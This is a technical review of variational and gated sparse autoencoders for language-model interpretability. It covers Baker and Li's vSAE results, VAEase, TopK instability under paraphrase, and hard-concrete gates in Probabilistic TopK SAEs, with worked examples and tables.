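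*Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs* reports the next runs, which used a dictionary of 8,192 latents on GELU-1L, a small one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda trained. With Gaussian, Laplace or spike-and-slab priors and no selection rule, all 8,192 latents stayed active whatever the settings. This is unavoidable in the Gaussian case because a draw from a normal distribution is never exactly zero. The spike-and-slab prior can produce exact zeros, so its result more likely reflects the implementation, and code changes might fix it, according to the write-up. An ordinary SAE without TopK had the same problem in these runs.

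TopK gave direct control over the number of active latents, so the later vSAEs all combine Gaussian sampling with TopK. In the preliminary runs, this combination did not appear to hurt reconstruction. With a KL weight of 0.01, it explained 0.72 of the variance in the activations, compared with 0.71 for an ordinary TopK SAE. This difference is within the noise, since the curves moved by about 0.02 between logging steps.

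### The loss and the order of operations

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, give the full model. For each activation:

1. The encoder computes a mean μᵢ for every latent.
2. The model adds independent standard normal noise, so zᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ.
3. TopK keeps the k largest noisy values and sets the rest to zero.
4. The decoder reconstructs the activation from what is left.

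The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + β KL(N(μ, I) ‖ N(0, I)),

where I is the identity matrix, so both the approximate posterior and the prior have variance 1 in every latent. In the later, rewritten version of the paper, TopK ranks the noisy values by absolute size, so a large negative draw can win a place as easily as a large positive one. In every version the noise comes before the selection, so it affects which latents are active as well as how large they are.

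The paper's abstract describes the posteriors as learned, but the encoder learns only their means. The divergence is the magnitude term of the spike-and-slab formula, with every latent always on:

KL = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²).

When σᵢ² = 1, the terms σᵢ² − 1 and log σᵢ² are both zero, which leaves ½‖μ‖², an L2 penalty on the vector of means μ. Without the noise, the vSAE is a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty on its latents.

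An L2 penalty shrinks latents without making them sparse. For one isolated latent with an atom of length 1 and projection s, the best mean is s/(1 + β/2). At β = 1 the mean is two thirds of the projection, so small values stay nonzero, whereas an L1 penalty would set them to zero.

The fixed variance also means that the vSAE can't represent uncertainty that differs between latents or inputs. The encoder assigns every latent a variance of 1 on every input, whether the activation is clear or ambiguous. The prior has the same variance, so conditioning on the activation shifts the centre of each latent's distribution but never narrows it. For the isolated latent, without TopK and with β = 1, the free energy is lowest at a variance of 1/3, so the vSAE's variance is three times too large even under the model's own assumptions.

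If the encoder could learn the variance, the best value in this simple case would be β/(2 + β). At β = 0.01 that is about 0.005, or a standard deviation of 0.07, which is almost no noise. *Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs* lists learned variance as an option in its code. If the good TopK runs used it, the small KL weight would explain why sampling did not worsen their results.

### The first explanation: the KL term kills latents

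Baker and Li (2025) trained vSAEs and TopK SAEs on activations from the first layer of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. Each SAE had 2,048 latents and was trained for 20,000 steps on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. They compared the two types at k = 64, 128, 256 and 512. The vSAE was worse at preserving the language model's predictions. It explained slightly less variance, except at k = 256, where the two tied, but its reconstructions had slightly higher cosine similarity to the original activations. The biggest difference was that the vSAE had far more dead latents.

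Baker and Li blamed the KL term, an L2 penalty that applies to all 2,048 latents and pulls the means of the unselected ones towards zero. The reconstruction error affects only the k latents that TopK selects. They argued that many latents therefore shrink until they never activate, leaving a smaller working dictionary that reconstructs less well. The August post, which used GELU-1L, gives the same explanation.

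The estimate that the vSAE had 82% fewer living latents is unreliable. It is based on 1,227 histogram entries for the vSAE and 6,970 for the SAE, but 6,970 is more than three times the stated dictionary size. The benchmark plots also show many dead latents in the vSAE, so the claim that it had fewer living latents is more credible than the 82% figure.

The vSAE did better on two tests of whether latents separate concepts. The first removes latents linked to an irrelevant cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession, and checks whether a classifier stops relying on the cue. The second removes the latents for one class and checks whether other classes are affected. Here, removing vSAE latents affected the other classes less, but it also affected the target class less. In the body of the paper, Baker and Li read both results as support for their hypothesis. In the conclusion,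 they reject it, attribute the gains to the smaller dictionary, and say that variational methods aren't a promising direction for SAEs.

### The rewritten study: sampling does the damage

In the third version of the paper, Baker and Li returned to GELU-1L and separated the two changes that distinguish a vSAE from a TopK SAE. They used 2,048 latents and k = 256, and trained each variant with 13 random seeds.

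| Variant | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Without sampling | 0.900 |
| With sampling and the KL term | 0.329 |
| With sampling, KL term removed | 0.351 |

Sampling lowers explained variance by 0.571, and removing the KL term recovers only 0.022 of that, or 3.9%. This is evidence against the claim in earlier versions of the study that the KL term was the main cause of the loss. In the rewritten study, 24% of the selected latents, about 61 of the 256 on each input, had a mean of zero. The encoder had detected no evidence for these latents, and they were selected because of noise alone.

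The drop is much larger than in the 2025 Pythia results, where the two models explained almost the same variance at k = 256. The language model and the training data differ, which may be why. Another possible reason is that a benchmark may use the encoder's means without the noise.

An idealised example shows why adding noise before selection increases the error so much. Suppose 256 of the 2,048 latents are truly active on an input, each with a mean of 3, and the rest have a mean of zero. Selecting the 256 largest noisy values by absolute size keeps about 203 of the active latents on average and replaces the other 53 with inactive ones. These inactive latents were selected because they drew extreme noise, so each adds about 6.5 to the squared error if overlap between atoms is ignored. The total error is about 42% of the squared length of the activation. If the model selected latents by their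 means and added the noise afterwards, it would select all 256 active latents and the error would be 11%.

### What selection Jaccard measures

Baker and Li measured the instability directly with the selection Jaccard. They ran the same input through the vSAE twice, with fresh noise each time, and divided the number of latents selected both times by the number selected at least once. The result ranges from 0, when the two selections share no latents, to 1, when they are identical.

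Two random selections of 256 latents from 2,048 would share 32 on average and cover 480 between them, for a chance level of 32/480, or 0.067. The vSAE's selection Jaccard ranged from 0.075 to 0.292 across the settings in the rewritten study. At the low end, the two passes share about 36 of their 256 latents, close to the 32 expected by chance. At the high end, they share about 116, the same number as if 104 latents were selected every time and the other 152 at random.

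Low agreement could reflect useful uncertainty. When several codes explain an activation equally well, samples from an accurate posterior should differ. In the two-atom example from the previous section, a sampler that followed the exact posterior would choose each atom in 45% of draws. Whether a low selection Jaccard is a fault therefore depends on where the disagreement comes from.

In the vSAE, the added noise is enough to produce it. The next table extends the idealised example, in which the same 256 latents are truly active on every pass and the activation contains no noise. Only the size of those latents' means changes.

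| Mean of the active latents | Active latents selected | Inactive latents selected | Selection Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 187 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 143 | 113 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 203 | 53 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 237 | 19 | 0.75 |

Means between about 1 and 2.4 would reproduce the whole published range, even though these inputs are unambiguous. Ambiguous data therefore aren't needed to explain the vSAE's instability. Real means vary from latent to latent, so the match is only weak evidence of the trained vSAE's actual values.

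If TopK counts as part of the decoder, the vSAE's loss at β = 1 is a valid free energy, and the share of passes that select a latent is its inclusion probability under the approximate posterior. This probability is miscalibrated in the row with means of 3, where each active latent gets 0.79 even though it is present every time.

The frequencies also don't depend on the noise in the data. Suppose two atoms have an overlap of 0.9, exactly one of the two features is present, and the activation equals the first atom. Its projections on the atoms are then 1 and 0.9. If the features are equally common and the data have a noise variance of 0.1, the posterior probability that the first feature is present is 0.73. With a noise variance of 0.01, it is 0.99995. A vSAE whose means equal the projections and that selects one latent would choose the first in 52% of passes in both cases, because its own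 noise has a variance of 1 regardless of the data.

High agreement is not good evidence of certainty either. An ordinary TopK SAE always gives the same code for the same input, so its selection Jaccard is 1 even when two atoms fit the activation equally well. Selection Jaccard measures how much a noisy model's code depends on the input rather than on the random draw, but not whether the remaining variation is justified.

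### Instability without injected noise

TopK codes can also be unstable without added noise, because small changes in the input can move a latent across the cutoff. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and grouped the latents by how often they activate. Rare latents stayed active 65% of the time in an SAE with 3,072 latents and k = 32, and 58.5% of the time in one with 12,288 latents and k = 128. Common latents stayed active more than 95% of the time in both SAEs.

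Huang and colleagues varied the number of latents and k separately to see which change mattered. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average figure for rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the number of latents moved it by only about 0.02. As k rose, reconstruction improved and the scores on either side of the cutoff became more crowded. The share of inputs where the last selected latent scored less than 0.01 above the next one rose from 10% to 54%.

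An active latent's distance from the cutoff predicted whether it would become inactive on the paraphrase. Of the latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest away. In one case, a rare latent ranked last of the 128 active latents, only 0.022 above the cutoff. On the paraphrase, which had the same content, it fell to rank 155 and became inactive.

This instability comes from the input, so it reflects the interpreted network's activations more than the vSAE's instability does, but it doesn't measure posterior uncertainty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some latents may track wording, which a paraphrase changes. The researcher also chooses k, which sets the cutoff, so the same latent on the same activation can be well above the cutoff at one k and close to it at another.

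Training can make the ordering more stable. Huang and colleagues added a loss that keeps latents active on the original text ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts they hadn't used to design the method, this raised the share of rare latents that stayed active from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no change in reconstruction. It didn't reduce the crowding at the cutoff, and it had no clear benefit on the larger Gemma 2 9B, where the cutoff was already less crowded. Another loss, which widened the gap at the cutoff on every input, cut the crowding from 54% of inputs to 27%, but it quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare latents less stable.

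A vSAE adds its own noise to this sensitivity to the input. Scores have different scales in different SAEs, so one can't compare Huang and colleagues' margins directly with the vSAE's unit noise. Within a given SAE, though, one can measure the effect of the noise by running the same input twice with fresh noise, and the effect of the input by running two paraphrases without noise.

### Thresholds fail differently

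Under TopK, each inactive latent that noise activates displaces another latent. JumpReLU compares each latent with its own threshold, so noise changes the number of active latents without displacing any. Suppose 1,792 latents have a mean of zero and every threshold is 0.5. Unit noise would push about 553 of them over the threshold on each pass. With thresholds of 2.18, only about 26 would cross, but an active latent with a mean of 2 would be missed more than half the time. Raising the learned thresholds therefore reduces false activations but misses more faint features.

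The preliminary GELU-1L runs fit this account but don't test it. JumpReLU was hard to train because it had no direct way to set the number of active latents. The ordinary version explained just under 70% of the variance at about 60 active latents, and the variational versions did worse.

### Moving the noise

The rewritten results don't support the 2025 paper's conclusion against variational SAEs in general. They show only that one design fails, the one that adds noise of fixed size before a hard selection. The most direct fix is to select latents by their means and add noise only to those selected. In the idealised example, this removes all the selection errors, but it leaves no uncertainty about which latents are active, because the selection is again deterministic.

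If the encoder learned a variance for each latent and input, it could give clear activations little noise. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) presents VAEase, a model that also uses the variance to indicate whether a latent is active. Other designs, such as Probabilistic TopK and random on-off gates, make the selection of latents random, so they can directly represent the probability that a latent is on.

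The rewritten study covers one layer of one very small language model, with one in eight latents active, so the size of the drop in explained variance may differ in larger models. The KL term reduces to an L2 penalty regardless of the language model.

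## VAEase and posterior variance as a sign of activity

Learning the variance doesn't fix a vSAE that adds its noise before TopK. In the sampled runs of their rewritten study, Baker and Li let the encoder choose each latent's standard deviation, and the noise was still 80 to 540 times the gap between the last latent selected and the next one. VAEase, which Yin Lu, Xuening Zhu, Tong He and David Wipf presented in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* at ICML 2025, has no TopK step. It uses the learned standard deviation to determine how much of each latent reaches the decoder. A small standard deviation marks a latent as active, but it measures how precisely the model encodes the latent's value, not how likely the feature is to be present.

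### How a variational autoencoder switches a latent off

A latent with mean μ and standard deviation σ adds ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1) to a VAE's KL term. For a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, this is ½(0.01 + 4.61 − 1), or about 1.81 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the standard deviation is 1 instead, the latent matches the prior and adds nothing. A latent that doesn't reduce the reconstruction loss by more than it adds to the KL term therefore returns to the prior, where it passes only noise to the decoder.

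Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, call the resulting split between active and passive latents the polarised regime. Active latents have a variance far below 1. Passive latents have a mean near 0 and a variance near 1, and the decoder does not use them. On several data sets, this pattern appeared very early in training.

Some latents are active on certain inputs and passive on others. *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) calls these latents mixed and reviews the tests for activity. One test labels a latent passive if its KL divergence is below a threshold on a large enough share of the data. If that share were 95%, a latent for a feature present on 1% of inputs would count as passive, however precisely it encoded the feature. Clapham and colleagues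 propose measuring the entropy of a latent's means across the data. This measure doesn't require a Gaussian prior, but it can't reliably separate mixed latents from active ones, which is a serious limitation for interpretability, where nearly every useful latent should be mixed. They also found that passive latents, once rescaled, slightly improved classifiers, so a latent that looks passive may still carry some information.

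### Fixed and adaptive sparsity

Lu and colleagues start from weaknesses in both kinds of autoencoder. In an SAE with a sparsity penalty, halving every latent and doubling every atom leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves an L1 penalty. Training needs a second penalty or a limit on the atoms' length to prevent this, and the results depend on their settings. An L1 penalty also leaves no clear gap between small and large latents. A logarithmic penalty separates them, but it can trap training in poor local minima. TopK avoids the scaling problem by fixing the number of active latents, even though some inputs need more than others.

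An ordinary VAE has no sparsity penalty to tune and can learn the noise variance γ along with its other parameters, but it tends to use the same latents on every input. With a linear decoder, noise of variance σ² in a latent adds σ²‖w‖² to the expected squared error, where w is the latent's atom.

If a latent has an atom of length 1 and returns to the prior when its feature is absent, it adds 1 to the expected squared error on each of those inputs. For a feature present on 1% of inputs, this noise would affect the other 99%. Shrinking the atom to zero would remove the noise, but the model would no longer represent the feature.

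In a linear VAE, the best posterior variance for a latent with a fixed atom w is γ/(γ + ‖w‖²), where γ is the noise variance. This doesn't depend on the input x. With an atom of length 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the best standard deviation is 0.30 whether the feature is present or absent. The variance can therefore show that a latent is used somewhere in the data, but not which inputs use it.

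A nonlinear decoder could get around this by reserving some latents to indicate which others are in use. Lu and colleagues argue that this scheme is hard to learn and that a decoder powerful enough to implement it can also overfit.

### The gate

VAEase replaces the sampled code z at the decoder's input with

z̃ = (1 − σ) ⊙ z,

where σ is the vector of standard deviations from the encoder and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The rest of the loss stays the same, and the model needs no new parameters. When a latent returns to the prior, 1 − σ is zero and the decoder receives exactly zero instead of noise. Its atom can keep its full length for the inputs that need it. A latent with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 still sends 1.8 on average.

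| Standard deviation | KL cost with mean 0 (nats) | Noise variance at the VAE's decoder | Noise variance at VAEase's decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.008 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is σ²(1 − σ)². One equation in the appendix has σ²(1 − σ²) instead, but the definition gives the first form and the proofs use it. The noise vanishes when σ is 0 or 1, so the same latent can have a small σ on one input and a σ of 1 on the next.

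Lu and colleagues also considered giving the decoder σ as an input alongside z. They rejected this because the decoder could then reconstruct the activation from σ alone, with only a limited KL penalty.

Multiplying a latent and its prior by the same factor leaves the KL divergence unchanged, so VAEase's gate in effect gives the value z̃ a normal prior with standard deviation 1 − σ. The encoder sets this width after it has seen the input, whereas a genuine prior can't depend on the input. The VAEase loss is therefore not the free energy of a fixed probabilistic model, and minimising it doesn't bring the encoder's distribution closer to a posterior under such a model. As a result, σ has no guaranteed meaning as posterior uncertainty. This doesn't undermine Lu and colleagues' aim, which was to repurpose parts of the VAE for sparse coding and not to build a generative model.

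### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns data that lie on several manifolds, which are smooth surfaces of possibly different dimensions. It assumes that

- each manifold has a smooth, invertible map to ordinary space of its own dimension, at most one manifold is a single point, and none has probability concentrated on a lower-dimensional part;
- the encoder's means and the decoder's output change at a bounded rate as their inputs change (Lipschitz continuity);
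- the number of latents is at least the sum of the manifolds' dimensions;
- training reaches a global minimum, and the noise variance γ tends to zero.

Under these conditions the reconstruction error tends to zero, and on almost every input the number of active latents equals the dimension of that input's manifold. A latent counts as active here if its variance shrinks in proportion to γ. The variances of all other latents tend to 1, so in the limit no threshold is needed to separate the two groups. Lu and colleagues prove that an ordinary VAE fails on some data of this kind, such as a point lying on a line.

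The third condition excludes many of the cases SAEs are meant to handle. The proof gives each manifold its own block of latents. Suppose a network has 100 features and any two can be active together. The activations then lie on 4,950 planes, whose dimensions add up to 9,900, so the theorem would require 9,900 latents, whereas an ideal dictionary would reuse the same 100.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether each latent matches a feature. If two features span a plane, any two linearly independent directions in that plane give the correct count. Rolínek and colleagues show that independent Gaussian noise with learned variances pushes a VAE's decoder towards orthogonal directions. If this carries over to VAEase, it could represent two features with an overlap of 0.9 as two orthogonal mixtures of them.

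A second theorem supports the claim that VAEase is easier to train. For a single input and orthogonal atoms with fixed directions and adjustable lengths, the VAEase loss has one minimum, while an SAE's loss can have 2ᵈ minima in d dimensions. Orthogonal atoms don't overlap, so the theorem doesn't cover the competition between similar atoms that makes sparse coding hard.

### Experiments

Lu and colleagues compared VAEase with an ordinary VAE and three SAEs, one with an L1 penalty, one with a logarithmic penalty and one with TopK. The first synthetic data set had 500,000 points on three linear subspaces of a 40-dimensional space, and the models had 20 latents. The second had 800,000 points on four curved manifolds in 100 dimensions, and the models had 60 latents. The table gives the number of active latents found on each manifold.

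| Manifold | True dimension | VAEase | VAE | TopK SAE | L1 SAE | Log-penalty SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first | 4 | 5 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Linear, second | 4 | 4 | 13 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Linear, third | 4 | 4 | 13 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Curved, first | 5 | 5 | 17 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Curved, second | 5 | 5 | 21 | 12 | 26 | 28 |
| Curved, third | 10 | 11 | 20 | 18 | 39 | 39 |
| Curved, fourth | 10 | 11 | 19 | 19 | 29 | 31 |

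VAEase's count of active latents is within one of the true dimension in every case. On the linear data, the VAE uses 13 latents on each of the three subspaces, close to the 12 needed to cover all of them at once. The TopK SAE had k = 4 on these data, but its counts are 7 and 10 because it used different sets of four latents on different points, and Lu and colleagues averaged each latent over a whole manifold before counting. So the experiment tests whether a model uses a consistent set of latents for each manifold, but not whether it correctly identifies which latents are active on each input.

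For real data, they tuned the penalised SAEs to roughly match the VAE models' reconstruction error, then counted active latents per input. The language-model data were about 2.1 million 512-dimensional activations from an intermediate layer of a Pythia model.

| Model | Pythia: error | Pythia: active latents | Fashion-MNIST: error | Fashion-MNIST: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | 46.2 | 38.2 | 8.69 | 19.0 |
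| Log-penalty SAE | 45.1 | 58.2 | 8.95 | 17.8 |
| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 | 8.11 | 15.0 |
| VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 | 8.42 | 18.1 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 | 8.39 | 12.4 |

VAEase had both the lowest error and the fewest active latents on the Pythia activations and on embeddings of Yelp reviews. The results on images were closer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, VAEase had slightly lower error than TopK and used about the same number of latents (16.2 versus 16).

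The Pythia models had only 300 latents for 512 dimensions, so all the atoms could be orthogonal. The experiment is good evidence that VAEase compresses activations efficiently, but it doesn't test whether VAEase can tell overlapping features apart. Lu and colleagues say that explaining language models was outside the scope of their work.

### Why variance is not an inclusion probability

The standard deviation measures how precisely a latent's value is specified. Baker and Li give an upper limit of about ½ log(1 + Var(μ)/σ²) nats on the information a noisy latent can carry, where σ is the standard deviation and Var(μ) is the variance of the latent's means across inputs. If Var(μ) is 1, the limit is 2.31 nats for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.80 nats for a standard deviation of 0.5.

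A latent's standard deviation measures the spread of its value, so a standard deviation of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance that the latent is active. If the mean is 3, the value lies between 2 and 4 with 95% probability, so the latent is clearly in use. Even the sign of the value is uncertain if the mean is 0 with the same standard deviation.

The next table shows this difference for the isolated latent from earlier sections, with an atom of length 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. For several projections, it gives the standard deviation that minimises the VAEase loss and the inclusion probability under a spike-and-slab prior with a standard normal slab.

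| Projection | VAEase standard deviation | Inclusion probability, prior 0.01 | Inclusion probability, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Both measures respond to stronger evidence, so a smaller standard deviation goes with a more probable feature. But the VAEase loss has no parameter for how often a latent should be active, so with the atom and noise fixed, σ is the same for rare and common features. With a cutoff at 0.5, the latent would be classified as active at a projection of 0.9. If the feature's prior probability of being active is 0.01, that classification would be right only 11% of the time.

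In a spike-and-slab model, which has real on-off switches, a latent that is certainly off has a variance of zero because its value is exactly zero, while an unused VAEase latent has a variance of 1. In BeFOND, the on-off model from Vafaii and colleagues, the variance is zero whether a latent is certainly on or certainly off.

### From variance to a verdict

Real activations are noisy, so some standard deviations fall between the two extremes, and counting active latents requires a threshold. Lu and colleagues set it from the data by splitting the standard deviations into a low group and a high group so that the average variance within the groups is as small as possible. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but whether a latent counts as active then depends on the other latents. For example, a standard deviation of 0.6 counts as inactive if the others are 0.05, 0.1, 0.95 and 1, but as active if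 they are 0.4, 0.45, 0.95 and 1.

The excluded latents mattered little in a test on Fashion-MNIST. As more latents were masked, VAEase's reconstruction error stayed flat until only a few informative ones remained, then rose sharply. This supports using the threshold to find latents the decoder doesn't need, but it doesn't show that a feature is absent.

Two checks compare the verdicts on which latents are active with known facts about the data. The first is the count on synthetic manifolds, and the second uses class labels, which the models never saw in training. On Fashion-MNIST, the active sets of two images differed by an average of 0.68 latents if the images were from the same class and 2.11 if they were from different classes. On MNIST the figures were 0.31 and 0.49, out of about 16 active latents, so VAEase used almost the same set for every digit. The active set therefore carries some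 information about an image's class, but a class is not a feature that a single latent should track.

Neither check matches individual latents to known factors and tests, for each input, whether the factor was present when the latent was active. Without that comparison, we can't calculate an error rate for the on-off classification or convert a standard deviation into a probability. One could fit a curve that predicts the observed frequency of a known feature from μ and σ, but the resulting probabilities would depend on how common the feature was in the data used for the fit.

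## Probabilistic TopK and random on-off gates

A random gate can directly give the probability that a latent is on, which VAEase's standard deviation can't do because it describes the latent's value. Each latent is written as gm, where m is its size and g is a random gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on). Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models*, add gates of this kind to a TopK SAE. They argue that deterministic latents in existing SAEs deprive dead latents of gradients, and that the coefficients are uncalibrated and give no meaningful notion of uncertainty.

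The first complaint follows from how TopK training works. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) trains the plain TopK SAE on squared reconstruction error alone. Latents outside the k largest get no gradient, so a latent that never reaches the top k never learns. Random gates can let such a latent in, but this helps less as the gates become more certain. Suppose k = 1, the gates act before TopK, and an idle latent ranks second. It can enter the code when the first latent's gate is off, which happens on 10% of passes if that gate is on with probability 0.9, but on only 0.1% if the probability is 0.999.

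### The Binary Concrete gate

An ordinary random switch adds noise L, drawn from a logistic distribution, to a number a called the gate's logit, and turns on if the sum is positive. The probability of "on" is then sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The switch's output jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent gets no signal about whether to raise or lower a. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, replace the jump with a smooth curve:

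g = sigmoid((a + L)/T).

This is the Binary Concrete gate, and T is its temperature. The probability that g exceeds one half is sigmoid(a) at every temperature. Temperature determines how close g tends to be to 0 or 1, as these figures for a = 0 show.

| Temperature | Draws below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 2/3 | 38% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 2% |

The gradient of g with respect to a is g(1 − g)/T. At a temperature of 0.1, most draws give almost no gradient and a few give a very large one, so training is noisy. At higher temperatures the gradients are smoother, but the decoder learns from partly open gates. Maddison and colleagues switch to discrete gates at test time, so the decoder gets inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026), which predicts a gate for every latent on every input, avoids this mismatch with a straight-through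 estimator. The estimator uses a hard 0 or 1 in the forward pass and the smooth gate's gradient in the backward pass, which makes the gradient biased.

A Binary Concrete gate is never exactly zero, so it can't make a code sparse by itself. In a Probabilistic TopK SAE, the zeros have to come from TopK.

### The hard-concrete gate

*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) modifies the gate so that it can reach zero. The resulting hard-concrete gate stretches g from the interval (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1), then clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

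Its non-zero probability takes three steps to derive:

1. The stretched value is 1.2g − 0.1, which is positive when g is above 1/12.
2. The sigmoid exceeds 1/12 when its argument exceeds log(1/11), or −2.398. The gate is therefore non-zero when L > −a − 2.398T.
3. A logistic variable exceeds −c with probability sigmoid(c), so the probability of a non-zero gate is sigmoid(a + 2.398T).

Louizos and colleagues used a temperature of 2/3, which makes the probability of a non-zero gate sigmoid(a + 1.599). A gate with a logit of 0 is therefore non-zero with probability 0.83, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary switch. Irureta, Imaz and colleagues (2026) derive the same constant, 1.599, in *DPMA*, a method for compressing language models.

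| Gate logit | Above one half | Non-zero | Exactly 1 | Value at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0 |
| −1.6 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 1 |

The last column uses Louizos and colleagues' test-time rule, which drops the noise and clips 1.2 sigmoid(a) − 0.1. A gate with a logit of −2.4 is always off at test time, even though it was non-zero in 31% of training passes.

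"The probability that the gate is on" could mean any of the three middle columns, which range from 0.17 to 0.83 at a logit of 0. The probability that the gate is non-zero also depends on the temperature, which the researcher chooses to make training work. For the same encoder and activation, with a logit of 0, this probability is 0.56 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.92 at a temperature of 1.

### Expected L0

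The average number of non-zero latents is the sum of their probabilities of being non-zero. This holds even if the gates depend on one another, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The sum of probabilities is a smooth function of the logits, so training can penalise it directly, but it can't penalise the count directly.

With 16,384 hard-concrete gates at a logit of 0, the expected L0 is about 13,600. Ordinary on-off gates with the same logit would give 8,192. An expected L0 of 64 requires an average probability of 1/256 that a gate is nonzero, or a logit of about −7.1 if all gates have the same logit.

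Setting the expected number of open gates doesn't fix the number open on any single draw. Irureta and colleagues use hard-concrete gates to decide which sub-networks of a model to keep. They first push the expected number towards a budget, then switch to keeping exactly that many sub-networks, choosing those with the highest probabilities. When they removed the budget term from the first stage, virtually every gate stayed open until the switch. The gate probabilities rank the sub-networks under a particular budget, and a different budget would produce different probabilities for the same sub-network.

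Most of the evidence on hard-concrete gates comes from gates that permanently switch off part of a network. Louizos and colleagues gave each neuron one gate for the whole data set. On MNIST, they cut a network with layers of 784, 300 and 100 neurons to 219, 214 and 100, with a test error of 1.4%. An SAE's gates must instead determine whether each latent is on for a given input.

TopK is also a strong alternative to the gates. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared the two for making a language model's weights sparse on a toy task. The hard-concrete method had slightly higher loss at every sparsity level, even after two modifications. One of these set a minimum for the sparsity penalty, because the model often learned to turn off all its weights. The result may not carry over to latents, but it is a reason to keep TopK and add gates to it, as Li and colleagues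 do.

### Gates before or after TopK

Combining gates with TopK raises another question about what the probability refers to. Suppose k = 1 and two latents compete. Latent A has size 2 and its gate is on with probability 0.3. Latent B has size 1 and its gate is on with probability 0.9. The gates are independent, and each is either fully on or fully off, as Binary Concrete gates are in the low-temperature limit.

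| Procedure | A in the code | B in the code |
|---|---|---|
| TopK by size, then gates | 30% | 0% |
| Gates, then TopK | 30% | 63% |
| TopK by probability times size, no sampling | 0% | 100% |

B's gate probability is 0.9 in every row, but its frequency in the code ranges from 0 to 1. The abstract of the Probabilistic TopK paper doesn't specify the order, so "the probability that the latent is active" could mean either the gate's probability or how often the latent appears in the code.

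An advantage of applying the gates before TopK is that the latents then compete. In the earlier two-atom example, each latent had an exact inclusion probability of 0.45 and the two were almost never on together. Independent gates alone can't represent this pattern. With k = 1 and ties going to the first latent, gate probabilities of 0.45 and 0.83 reproduce it almost exactly, since the first latent is off in 55% of passes and the second enters the code in 83% of those. But the second gate's probability is then nearly twice its latent's inclusion probability, so the two can't be treated as the same. Training also isn't guaranteed to find these gate values.

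### Training for reconstruction or for a posterior

Whether a gate probability approximates a posterior depends mainly on the loss. For the isolated on-off latent from the start, with a projection of 0.9, a prior of 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.1, the posterior probability of being on is 0.36.

Suppose training minimises only the expected squared error of a sampled code. If turning the latent on lowers the error by 0.8, a gate probability of r lowers it by 0.8r on average, so the best r is 1. Adding an expected-L0 penalty of λr keeps the loss linear in r, so the best r is 1 if λ is below 0.8 and 0 if it is above. No penalty weight makes 0.36 the unique best value. With λ = 0.92, the random gate learns a hard code that turns the latent on at projections above 0.96, which is exactly the threshold of the most probable code.

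Letting the encoder set the size m as well doesn't help. The gate's randomness adds r(1 − r)m² to the squared error for an atom of length 1, and the encoder can remove this added error by making the gate certain. Neither the prior nor the noise variance affects this, so a gate trained this way can't adjust for how rare the feature is or how noisy the activations are.

The free energy has a different shape because its KL term includes r log r + (1 − r) log(1 − r), which favors uncertain gates and so moves the optimum to 0.36. In an appendix, Louizos and colleagues derive their loss from a spike-and-slab free energy by fixing the penalty for each open gate at λ and dropping the KL term for the gates. They advise keeping that term if the gates' uncertainty matters. Keeping it also lets the researcher state a prior, for example that gates are active 10% of the time.

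A trained gate's certainty is therefore weak evidence about the data. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), which uses hard-concrete gates to simplify another kind of network, suggests stopping training once most gate probabilities are below 0.01 or above 0.99. Reaching those thresholds is a sensible sign that the structure has settled, but it doesn't mean the gates are right 99% of the time.

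The abstract of the Probabilistic TopK paper mentions no prior, noise model or KL term. If the model keeps TopK's reconstruction loss, that loss also pushes its gates towards 0 and 1. Any intermediate values would then depend on the temperature, the limits of the encoder or unfinished training as much as on the evidence.

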